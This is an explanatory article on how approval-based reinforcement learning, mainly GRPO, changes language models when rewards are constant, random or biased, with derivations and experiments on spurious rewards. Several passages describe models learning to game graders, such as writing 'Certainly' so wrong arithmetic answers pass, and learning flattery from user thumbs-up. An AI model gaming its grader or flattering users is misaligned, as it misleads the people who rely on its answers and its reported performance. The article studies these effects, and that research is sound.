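# What AI models learn when approval stops depending on their behavior

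## How approval trains a model, and when it carries no information

Developers build a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, in stages. They first train a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions well. Later stages train it to do so. In one of them, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. The score stands for approval and may come from a user who clicks a thumbs-up, paid raters who compare answers, a program that checks a sum, or a second model acting as judge.

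Training on approval works as long as approval separates better answers from worse ones. But users may praise nearly everything, a test suite may pass broken programs, or a model may become so good at its training problems that every answer gets full marks. Training continues in all these cases, and it isn't obvious what the model then learns. That depends largely on what still affects the approval, and explaining why requires looking at how a click or a pass mark changes the model's behavior.

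### From a score to a change in behavior

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt and draws its answer at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Training on approval changes only the probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives ChatGPT a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

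The rating is a number, the reward. Paying people to rate every training answer would cost far too much, so developers often train a reward model, a separate model that learns from a stock of human ratings or comparisons to predict how much people would approve of an answer. In the standard version, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives, the predicted chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their two scores. Add ten points to every score and every prediction stays the same. Where a task has checkable answers, developers can use a grader instead: an answer checker, a test suite or a judging model that passes or fails each answer. (Papers usually call it a verifier.)

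A reward of 0.8 might be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one, so training methods subtract a baseline, usually the average reward for the same prompt. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse an answer did than expected. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one, with larger changes for advantages further from zero.

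Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, makes this comparison especially plain. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, describe the recipe that pairs it with automatic graders as the basis of most open reasoning models. The software samples a group of G answers to one prompt, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives answer i the advantage

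$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a grader scores eight answers, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If four pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If seven pass, each pass gets about +0.38 and the single failure gets about −2.65. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) examines this disproportionate weight on the one answer that differs from the rest. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the approval doesn't change the model.

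The division also magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose a reward model scores four answers at 0.98 and four at 0.99. The advantages are −1 and +1, just as they would be for scores of 0 and 1 (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that many implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). A reward is saturated when it is so close to its maximum on nearly all answers that it barely separates them. Such a reward can still have a strong effect on the model if it varies at all, whether or not those differences are meaningful.

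Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the updates. Clipping limits how far one update can raise or lower the probability of a piece of text. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses an example to show that this limit holds back rare text more than common text. With the usual setting of 20%, a word fragment with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update. A fragment at 0.9 could rise to 1.08, so the limit doesn't restrict its increase, since a probability cannot exceed 1. The KL penalty is a training term that pulls the policy back toward a fixed earlier version of the model. *DeepSeekMath* includes it, *DAPO* leaves it out, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* many adaptations for reasoning models now switch it off.

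Researchers also track policy entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team saw entropy fall quickly in their first GRPO runs, until the sampled answers in some groups were nearly identical. Such answers tend to earn identical rewards, even from a perfect grader.

### Generous graders and informative ones

It is tempting to measure the problem by how much a grader approves. But a generous grader can be useful and a harsh one useless. What counts is the difference in how it treats good and bad answers, which statisticians call Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, build their analysis of faulty graders around it:

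J = (share of good answers approved) − (share of bad answers approved)

A perfect grader has J = 1. When J = 0, the grader is equally likely to approve good and bad answers, so its approval carries no information about quality. When J is below zero, the grader is more likely to approve a bad answer than a good one.

A grader that approves 98% of good answers and 96% of bad ones has a J, the difference between those rates, of 0.02. If half of the model's answers are good, this grader rejects only 3% of answers, and a third of those it rejects are good. A grader that approves 99% of good answers and 60% of bad ones is also lenient, passing about 80% of the same answers, but its J is 0.39. About 98% of the answers it rejects are bad, so a model could learn a good deal from those rejections. A grader that approves 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones looks strict, but its J is 0, so its verdicts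 carry no more information about answer quality than approving everything would.

Rad and colleagues derive that, under GRPO's normalization, the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad answers by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When half the answers are good, this gap is about 0.97 for the lenient grader and 0.12 for the one that approves nearly everything. The second grader's J is about twenty times lower, but its gap is only eight times lower, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small when rewards are nearly uniform.

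J can change during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random grading errors, which depend only on whether the answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on the prompt and the answer. Random errors occur at the same rates throughout training, but the rates of systematic errors can change because the model may learn to write answers that trigger or avoid them. A J measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of the same grader's J a few hundred updates later.

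### Three ways to lose contact with quality

A grader with J = 0 ignores quality, but its approval may still depend on other things. People often call all such feedback "meaningless", although its effect on training is quite different depending on what, if anything, determines the approval.

Approval may never vary, either because the user clicks thumbs-up on everything or because the model has mastered the problems and the grader correctly passes every answer. All advantages are then zero, so the reward does not change the model.

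Approval may instead be drawn at random, independently of the prompt and the answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats random reward as the standard example of feedback out of line with the true goal. A coin toss gives J = 0, just as universal praise does, but its advantages are not zero. A group of eight nearly always includes both answers that win the toss and answers that lose it, and the software raises the probabilities of the winners and lowers those of the losers. The advantages are as large as a perfect grader would produce on a problem the model solves half the time. These updates favor good answers no more than bad ones, but each one still alters the model.

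Approval may also ignore quality and track something else. Suppose a user approves every flattering answer and no others, and half the good answers and half the bad ones contain flattery. The user approves 50% of each, so J is again zero, and someone who looked only at correctness could not tell this user from the coin. But training on this user's approval increases flattery, because in every group with both kinds of answer, the flattering ones get positive advantages and the plain ones get negative advantages. The likely result is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

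Real feedback tends to carry information about both the quality of a response and how pleasant it is. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one reward signal among several. It considered them often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it also concluded that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

An approval signal can also start out informative and stop being so during training. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues set a grader for arithmetic problems to pass all correct answers and any wrong answer containing the word "Certainly". Passing such a wrong answer is an exploitable false positive, meaning a wrong approval that depends on a feature the model can learn to produce. The grader is informative at first because most wrong answers lack the word. Once the model has learned to write "Certainly" every time, every answer passes and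 approval no longer varies.

### How often near-universal approval gives no signal

Literally universal approval is rare. The more realistic question is what happens when a user or grader approves, say, 97% of answers to a prompt. Under GRPO, the reward has an effect only if at least one answer in the group gets a different verdict from the rest. If each answer wins approval independently with probability p, the chance that all eight in a group win it is p⁸, and the chance that all eight fail is (1 − p)⁸. The chance that a group gives no reward signal is therefore

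p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

*Stable-MM-R1* (2026) states the general formula, with the group size in place of the eight. At p = 0.5 the result is under 1%. At 0.97 it is about 78%, and at 0.99 about 92%. Larger groups help, as the formula yields for the sizes used in *DAPO* (16 answers per prompt) and *DeepSeekMath* (64):

| Approval probability p | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
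| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.97 | 78% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Even 64 answers to the same prompt leave more than half of the groups silent at 99% approval.

The formula holds for a single prompt, and applying it to an average across prompts greatly underestimates how many groups give no signal. If a model passes 99% of the time on half its prompts and 1% of the time on the others, its average is 50%, but about 92% of its groups of eight still give no signal. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, collected 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from a small Qwen model. Graders approved about 26% of the answers overall. From that average, the formula predicts identical rewards in about 9% of groups, but Xin found them in about 65%. Differences in difficulty between prompts could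 account for much of the gap, though Xin did not separate their effect from that of errors the grader repeats within a group. In a training run logged in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), 54.75% of 800 groups failed entirely and 14.5% passed entirely, so fewer than a third contained both passing and failing answers. Groups without a signal are therefore an ordinary part of this kind of training, even with accurate graders, and excessive approval makes them more common.

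As approval nears 100%, the reward's standard deviation also shrinks. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* that for pass-or-fail rewards it equals the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the approval rate. The standard deviation is 0.5 at 50% approval, 0.17 at 97% and 0.10 at 99%, and the expected strength of the update shrinks with it.

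The remaining disapprovals can still do harm. A lone failure among eight answers carries seven times the weight of each success, and some training systems select for such mixed groups. *DAPO* discards every group whose answers all pass or all fail and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. At 99% approval, that means generating about thirteen groups of eight for each one kept, and the model learns only from these exceptions. This efficiently finds whatever causes the rare complaints, whether that is real mistakes or users' dislike of being contradicted.

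A model can still change when the advantage is zero. Xin notes that the KL penalty, where developers use one, still applies when the reward-driven part of the update vanishes. The penalty may then move a model that has drifted from its earlier version back toward it.

### What might happen to the model

These mechanics suggest four possible outcomes for a model when its approval no longer depends on quality. The simplest is that the model stays the same, because identical rewards cancel out and no other training term changes the policy.

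The policy may also drift, changing according to which answers the software happened to sample and reward, without any consistent preference. Rad and colleagues expect this drift at J = 0.

Even when rewards carry no information, training may amplify tendencies the model already has. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive versions of the open model OLMo-2 on random rewards and found that early versions improved little at arithmetic, while later ones improved a lot in some runs. Since the rewards held no information about which answers were correct, they attribute the difference to abilities that the later versions had acquired but not fully used. Researchers still disagree about how much random rewards improve models, if at all.

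The remaining possibility is that the model learns whatever still affects the reward, such as flattery, a favored opening word, or an answer format that a checker wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including answers it approves by mistake. These outcomes can also follow one another in a single run. A model might learn to flatter until every answer gets a thumbs-up, then stop changing and keep flattering.

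## What the mathematics predicts

Training methods use explicit formulas to turn approval into changes in a model, so researchers can calculate what happens when the reward is constant, nearly constant or random. Most of these calculations cover one prompt with a few possible answers. They omit a great deal, but they show which outcomes follow from the training rule alone and which require another cause, such as a bias in the grader or a side effect of clipping.

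### When every answer gets the same reward

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. For one prompt, the expected update is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - b\bigr)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$$

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and b is the baseline. The last term, a gradient, is the change in the parameters that most quickly makes answer y more likely.

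Suppose every reward equals c. Because π(y) ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y), the sum reduces to (c − b) times the gradient of the total probability of all answers. That total is 1 whatever the parameters are, so its gradient is zero. Universal approval or disapproval therefore produces no change on average, with any baseline or none.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, extended the result to rewards that are only nearly constant. They proved that the expected gradient for a prompt obeys

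$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma \cdot \text{STD}^{2/3}$$

where V is the expected reward, L the length of the answer, γ a measure of how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and STD the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own answers. If the standard deviation falls to an eighth, the bound falls to a quarter. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula. A prompt on which every answer scores 0.1 is as stuck as one on which every answer scores 0.99.

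This also happens in practice. In three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a collection of text-generation tasks, Razin and colleagues found many prompts for which the model's answers all earned nearly the same poor reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved them. Their optimizer, Adam, rescales the update for the whole batch, not for each prompt separately, so these prompts still contributed a negligible share. Training the model to imitate good outside examples worked better, because the gradient for imitation doesn't depend on differences in reward. On some datasets, imitation on 1% of the prompts followed by reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward achieved when the imitation phase used all of them.

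Individual updates can be large even when their average is zero. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good answers, each with a probability of 50%, and a single number, the logit, sets the split, with zero meaning even. The reward is 1 for either answer, the step size is 1, and there is no baseline. If the model gives the first answer, the update raises the logit by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the probability of that answer rises to about 62%. If the model gives the second answer, the probability of the first falls to about 38%. The two changes cancel on average, but each makes the model more likely to repeat the answer it just gave. With a baseline of 1, reward minus baseline is zero and the model stays at 50%.

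GRPO's baseline, the group mean, does this automatically whenever a group is unanimous. (Strictly, the formula then asks for zero divided by zero, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) calls the advantage undefined, but the small constant in the denominator makes it zero.)

When the baseline is too low, most rewards exceed it, so the update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it just did, good or bad. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behavior in *Beyond variance reduction*. With a high baseline, the model becomes less likely to repeat what it just did and keeps trying alternatives for longer.

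One experiment tested whether the baseline affects more than noise by comparing two baselines that gave updates of exactly the same variance. The test problem had three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on one option, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all fifteen runs found the best option. In a simpler problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the option worth 0. Larger steps made this more common.

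*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains the mechanism. When all rewards are positive and no baseline is subtracted from them, drawing the same answer several times in a row by chance makes the alternatives exponentially less likely, fast enough that the model may never try the best answer again. The paper proves that using the average reward as the baseline prevents this. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. Baselines are usually said to help by reducing the variance of the updates, but in this setting the variance is unbounded with or without one.

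Both groups studied a variant called natural policy gradient, which divides each step by the probability of the sampled answer, so it takes very large steps for rare answers. Chung and colleagues prove a more favorable convergence result for ordinary gradient steps in the two-option problem, so permanent lock-in isn't inevitable. But a developer who reinforced every response that got a thumbs-up, without comparing its rating to the average, would strengthen whatever the model already tended to write.

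When the advantage is zero, the KL penalty and any other terms that developers have added to training act without opposition. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, write training as a flow of probability among answers, driven by the reward, an entropy bonus (a term that rewards variety) and a KL penalty. When two answers get equal rewards, their formula reduces to

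$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -a\,z - k\,(z - z_0)$$

where z is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, z₀ is the same quantity in the fixed earlier version of the model, and a and k are the weights of the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. With only the KL penalty, the model returns to its earlier self. With only the entropy bonus, it spreads its probability evenly over all answers, nonsense included. With equal weights it stops halfway: an answer that was once 16 times as likely as another ends up 4 times as likely.

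Training a model to imitate its own approved answers also continues to change it when every answer is approved. STaR, a method for improving reasoning, trains a model on its own solutions that passed a check. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis, the log-ratio of two approved answers' probabilities, p₁ and p₂, grows at a rate of (p₁ − p₂)/ρ, where ρ is the share of all answers that pass. When every answer passes, ρ is 1 and the rate is still positive whenever p₁ is greater than p₂, so the answer that starts out more likely eventually dominates.

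This prediction depends on how they model imitation. The identity at the start of this argument gives a milder result, in which a single imitation step on fresh, unfiltered answers averages to zero and the model moves only because of random variation in the sample. The model moves on either account, because nothing cancels the individual steps.

### Small differences with large effects

Under GRPO, scores of 0.980, 0.981, 0.982 and 0.983 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which concerns language models that make recommendations, proves that the advantages don't change when all the rewards in a group are multiplied by the same positive number or have the same number added to them. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers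 per prompt, the advantages depend only on which answer scored higher.

So the division can undo the vanishing that Razin and colleagues proved. It restores the update to full strength when all answers get nearly the same score, as in the example, but only in part when the spread is small because a pass-or-fail grader passes nearly every answer.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives what training maximizes when rewards are pass-or-fail and groups are large. Without the division, training maximizes the approval rate p. With it, training maximizes (2/π) arcsin √p, which is steepest near 0 and 1, so the easiest and hardest prompts get extra weight. When a single logit controls p, the expected update is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and to √(p(1 − p)) with it. Raising approval from 50% to 99% therefore shrinks the update about 25-fold without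 the division and about 5-fold with it.

Whether a restored update helps depends on whether the small differences in score reflect quality or noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003. Early in training, true quality might vary by 0.1 within a group, so noise accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance in the scores. Near the ceiling, true quality might vary by only 0.001, so noise accounts for 90%. The advantages are equally large in both cases. Removing the division improved results in experiments with noisy, finely graded rewards, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards.

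*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error of the normalized gradient. For a given amount of noise in the update, this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so it is ten times as high for a prompt with a tenth of the variance.

A pass-or-fail grader can produce a cruder version of this. If a user approves seven answers and accidentally rejects the eighth, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −0.875 without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says this makes nearly unanimous groups "louder" than contested ones. It recommends Dr. GRPO, a variant that keeps the subtraction and drops the division. If the slips are truly random, they affect every kind of answer in proportion and average out over many groups, though they cause large random steps along the way. If the user's rare rejections all go to answers that contradict the user, their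 effects don't average out.

Image generation provides a clear example of a consistent bias. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied text-to-image models whose reward models scored each picture separately. Pictures made from the same prompt got nearly identical scores, and GRPO turned the tiny gaps into large advantages. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage and show that the size of the gradient is inversely proportional to the spread of the scores. As training went on, the scores kept rising while the pictures got worse. The generator drifted toward oversaturated colors when trained with the reward model HPSv2 and toward an unnaturally dark style when trained with UnifiedReward.

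Those pictures changed in a consistent direction. Dividing by the spread amplifies a change but cannot set its direction, so the direction must have come from a slight, steady preference in each reward model. For this reason, Wang and colleagues argue that shrinking the advantages would only slow the decline. They instead have a model compare the pictures in pairs and use each picture's win rate as its reward, which raised the overall score on their own benchmark by 5.84%. The method relies on the comparing model being fairer than the scoring model. If it also slightly preferred dark pictures, that preference could decide every comparison between otherwise equal pictures.

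*Expand and Prune* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same clustering of picture scores and reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that advantages fade when scores crowd together. The paper's bound shows that this happens only when the spread becomes comparable to the small constant in the denominator; when the two are equal, the advantages halve. Its experiment supports the narrower point that pictures near the group's average added little, since training on the 12 pictures out of 24 with the most widely spread scores worked better than training on all 24.

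### When approval is random or misleading

Rad and colleagues derived an equation for how the share of bad answers changes under an unreliable grader. Their simplest version has one prompt and two kinds of answer. The model gives a bad answer with probability p, and a logit z controls p.

Raising z makes bad answers more likely. A sampled bad answer moves z by its advantage times (1 − p), and a sampled good answer moves it by its advantage times −p. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives an expected change in z of

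$$-p(1-p)\,\bigl(A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{bad}}\bigr)$$

where the A's are average advantages. The gap between them is J divided by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Since p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as z, the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

with η the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Everything on the right is positive except the minus sign and possibly J, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, bad answers die out. If J is below zero, they take over. If J is exactly zero, p has no systematic tendency to move.

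Rad and colleagues summarize the case of positive J as "rate, not fate," meaning that a poor grader delays the result but doesn't change it. Solving the equation for particular graders shows how long the delay can be. The times below are for reducing bad answers from 50% to 10%, in units where η is 1.

| Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | J | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 5.3 |
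| 99% | 60% | 0.39 | 10 |
| 98% | 96% | 0.02 | 103 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no systematic change |
| 60% | 99% | −0.39 | bad answers increase |

A grader that approves 60% of bad answers less than doubles training time. With one that approves nearly everything, training takes about ten times longer still. In practice, it would be even slower than the table shows, because the equation assumes large groups. With groups of eight and 97% approval, most groups are unanimous and contribute nothing, which reduces the speed to about 43% of the calculated value.

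Progress also slows as the model improves. With a perfect grader, going from 10% bad answers to 1% takes 2.7 times as long as going from 50% to 10%. Under the equation, a model that never gives a good answer cannot learn to give one, because it has no good answers to reinforce.

At J = 0, the formula works for a grader that decides by coin toss but fails for one that approves everything, because σ is then also zero. A reward that is always the same has no effect on training anyway.

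The derivation doesn't depend on what "good" means, so it applies to any yes-or-no property of an answer. The user described earlier approves only flattering answers, so J is 0 for correctness and 1 for flattery. The equation therefore predicts that flattery grows as fast as correctness would under a perfect grader. If flattering answers were wrong more often than other answers, J for correctness would be negative, and accuracy would fall even though the user did not object to correct answers.

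### How chance can pick a winner

The equation describes averages over infinitely many samples. Real training draws only a few answers at a time, so when a coin toss decides the reward, some answers are rewarded more often than others by chance. Rad and colleagues compare the result to genetic drift. In a small population, a gene variant that neither helps nor harms its carriers still becomes more common or rarer, because chance affects which animals breed. Over time one variant may replace all the others, which biologists call fixation.

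In their model, the random movement per update is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G, where G is the group size, so groups of 64 drift half as far as groups of 16. The movement is largest when the probabilities are evenly split and disappears when one answer has all the probability, so a policy that reaches that extreme tends to stay there.

Drift has no preferred direction, so an answer's average share across many runs stays equal to its starting share. If each run ends with the model always giving one answer, the probability that it settles on a particular answer equals that answer's starting share. For example, a model that starts out right 70% of the time on a prompt would end up always right in 70% of runs, on average, and always wrong in the other 30%. Its average accuracy across many runs would still be 70%.

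Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use drift to explain the common complaint that training leaves reasoning models with fewer ways of solving a problem. An accurate grader gives all correct solutions the same reward. In their analysis, GRPO then preserves the ratios among correct solutions on average, so a method that was four times as common as another stays four times as common. But nothing keeps the rarer method from disappearing, and the noise of small batches eventually leaves the model with one method or a few.

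Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, agree that the reward is indifferent among correct solutions but argue that training actively favors the commoner ones. They calculate that the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers at each update is

$$\eta\,A^{+} K\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

where A⁺ is the advantage of a correct answer, K the number of samples, and π₁ and π₂ the two probabilities. Whichever answer is ahead pulls further ahead. A rare answer eventually stops appearing in the samples at all. At a probability of 1%, it turns up in only about 8% of groups of eight.

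The predictions differ because they rest on different assumptions about an update. Suppose one correct method has a probability of 40%, another has 10%, and all other answers are wrong. In a group of eight answers, the first method appears 3.2 times on average and the second 0.8 times. Lochab and colleagues let each appearance raise a method's logit by the same amount, as ordinary gradient steps do in a simple table of answers, so the first method's logit rises four times as much. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a geometry like that of natural policy gradient, which compensates for how often each answer appears, so both methods' probabilities grow by the same percentage. Rad and colleagues, who use ordinary gradients, also find that the most probable good answer comes to dominate. Lochab and colleagues confirmed their account in a small simulation with three correct outputs, but it shares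 their theory's assumptions. Neither description exactly captures language models, which update billions of shared parameters.

The two accounts agree when approval is uninformative. The push that Lochab and colleagues describe is proportional to the advantage of approved answers. When every answer is approved, that advantage is zero. When a coin flip decides approval, a common answer receives more rewards than a rare one but also more penalties, so the push averages to zero and only drift remains. If a model loses variety systematically and fast, the likelier explanation is that approval still favored some answers over others, or that another part of the training method caused the loss.

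Drift may not reduce variety steadily. *Exploration vs Exploitation* calculates how policy entropy changes on average after one small, unclipped update with coin-toss rewards. With two answers, entropy falls if each has a probability between 17.6% and 82.4%, but rises if the split is more lopsided. This happens because the curve relating entropy to the logit is shaped like a hill with long tails. Near the top, steps to either side lower entropy on average. On the tails, a step toward the middle raises entropy more than an equal step outward lowers it.

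This conflicts with the prediction of inevitable takeover because the genetic-drift equations leave out the average effect of that curvature. At a 95% to 5% split, the calculation that includes the effect predicts that the policy recovers a little on average, while the genetic-drift calculation predicts no tendency in either direction and an increasing risk that the rare answer disappears. The theory alone can't determine which effect dominates, because that depends on the step size and on how often the policy still samples the rare answer.

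### How clipping turns noise into a trend

Clipping, which limits how far a probability can move during training on one batch of answers, gives random rewards a consistent effect. The limits matter because training software usually takes several steps on the same batch. Suppose a word fragment has probability 0.01 and another fragment has nearly all the rest. Without clipping, a random reward would move the rare fragment to either 0.015 or 0.005 with equal chance, so its average would stay at 0.01. An upper limit of 20% alone stops the rise at 0.012, which lowers the average to 0.0085 and makes the dominant fragment more likely. A lower limit of 20% alone stops the fall at 0.008, which raises the average to 0.0115.

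*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats the general case by splitting the change in entropy after an update into a part from the reward and a part from each clipping limit. When the reward is random and symmetric, the reward's part is zero to a first approximation. Under the paper's conditions, the upper limit then lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it.

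The result depends on the lopsided probabilities typical of language models, where one fragment dominates and the upper limit holds back only the rare alternatives. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Park and colleagues found that one fragment had a probability of at least 0.7 at 88% of the positions in the model's answers, and at least 0.99 at 63% of them. Further training raised both figures. When they started from an untrained network, whose probabilities are almost even, clipping under random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

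With both limits at the usual 20%, the possible rise and fall in the simple example above would be equal, since the fragment's probability ends at 0.012 or 0.008. In Park and colleagues' experiments, however, the upper limit has the larger effect and entropy falls. This may be partly because the limits aren't equally far away in proportional terms. A 20% rise changes the logarithm of the probability by 0.18, while a 20% fall changes it by 0.22, so text that is becoming more likely reaches its limit sooner.

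Rad and colleagues' conclusion that clipping hardly matters seems to contradict this, but it depends on the grader being informative. In their derivation, clipping affects only terms proportional to the square of the learning rate. When steps are small, these terms are tiny next to the main term, which is proportional to J. At J = 0, when the grader is useless, the main term disappears and only the small terms remain, so clipping can be decisive.

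A model's answers can become narrower without getting better. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that clipping provides no useful learning signal under random rewards. For one set of realistic settings, it calculates that the unclipped part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping.

This comparison of sizes is weaker than it looks, because the random terms average to zero and the correction may not. Random terms largely cancel as they accumulate, while a steady bias adds up. If the whole correction always pointed the same way, it would catch up after roughly 300 terms. The stronger argument is that clipping strengthens outputs that are already likely, so it could raise accuracy only where the likely answer is also correct. Experiments are needed to establish how often random rewards have raised accuracy.

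### What the equations leave out

In their calculations, Rad and colleagues group all the texts a model might write into a few "reasoning modes", each with its own probability. A real model can phrase one solution in many ways, and losing some of those phrasings matters much less than losing a method, but the equations describe both losses in the same way.

The mathematical models also treat each prompt separately, as if the AI model kept a separate table of probabilities for every question. In a real AI model, prompts share parameters, so a chance push toward short answers on one question can shorten the answers to others. Sharing could slow drift, because the noise averages out over a large batch, but it could also spread the drift to prompts that never appeared in training. The mathematical models don't cover any effect that relies on skills carrying over from one task to another.

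The use of simple, small steps is less of a worry, at least for clipping. Park and colleagues tested their prediction on the Qwen model with real rewards and AdamW, the optimizer developers commonly use. They copied the model partway through training and gave the copies the same next update, changing only which limits were active. As the theory predicts, the lower limit raised entropy and the upper limit lowered it. The upper limit's effect was about two to three times as large.

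The assumption that a grader's error rates stay fixed is harder to defend. Rad and colleagues allow the rates to change and read their equation as giving the direction of learning at each moment, but their conclusion that grader errors affect the speed of learning and not its final result ("rate, not fate") holds only while J stays above zero. For the arithmetic grader that accepted wrong answers containing the word "Certainly", J starts close to 1 and falls toward zero as the model learns to use the word. Learning then stops, and any remaining wrong answers go uncorrected. The grader has changed the final result, even though it initially looked good enough to ensure eventual success.

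## Experiments with random rewards

When a coin toss decides which answers win approval, the theory predicts that a model will drift without improving on average. An experiment in June 2025 seemed to contradict this. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

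Consistently wrong rewards also raised scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticize the paper's evaluation, quote gains of 16.4 points for rewarding only the format of the answer and 24.6 points for rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label. These gains are less puzzling than those from a coin toss, because the rewards still depend on what the model writes.

The gains rarely carried over to other models. Shao and colleagues found that Llama3 and OLMo2 often didn't improve, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that the basic Llama models consistently got worse.

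Before training, 65% of the Qwen model's answers used what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, in which the model writes a program and then works out its output without running it. After training on spurious rewards, more than 90% did. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* adds that code use and accuracy on MATH-500 were correlated during training. So the training apparently strengthened a habit the model already had, and that habit happened to improve its accuracy. But random rewards alone shouldn't favor a common habit over a rare one, so something else must explain why code reasoning increased.

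### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, which under random rewards can make a model's most common habits even more common. In Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is writing code. If a model's most common habits don't help with mathematics, strengthening them wouldn't help either, which is consistent with the results for Llama and OLMo.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found support for part of this account in a simple choice among a few options, with no language involved. The learner drifted toward options it already favored under GRPO, but not under the plain policy gradient. They also trained language models on random rewards. With simpler methods, accuracy stayed flat, as one would naively expect. With GRPO and its predecessor PPO, it could rise or fall considerably, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use random rewards on purpose.

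Models trained with random rewards can improve without clipping, though clipping may well strengthen habits in some runs. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with and without clipping. They used Shao and colleagues' settings, including 16 answers per prompt and, for the runs with clipping, a limit of 20%. Clipping was active on at most 0.2% of the word fragments. Runs without it often improved on MATH-500, and runs with it sometimes got worse, the reverse of what the clipping account predicts. In a batch of 55 runs on OLMo-2 by Mao and colleagues, the software never recorded a probability outside the clipping limits. Five of the 30 runs with random rewards still gained more than ten points, and one of them rose from 16% to 85.5%.

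Models do not always improve by using more code. According to *Mirage or Method* (2025), earlier work found that the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model, unlike the math version, improved mainly by switching from code to ordinary language. On logic puzzles, correct rewards also reduced the general-purpose model's use of code, while random rewards had no significant effect on it.

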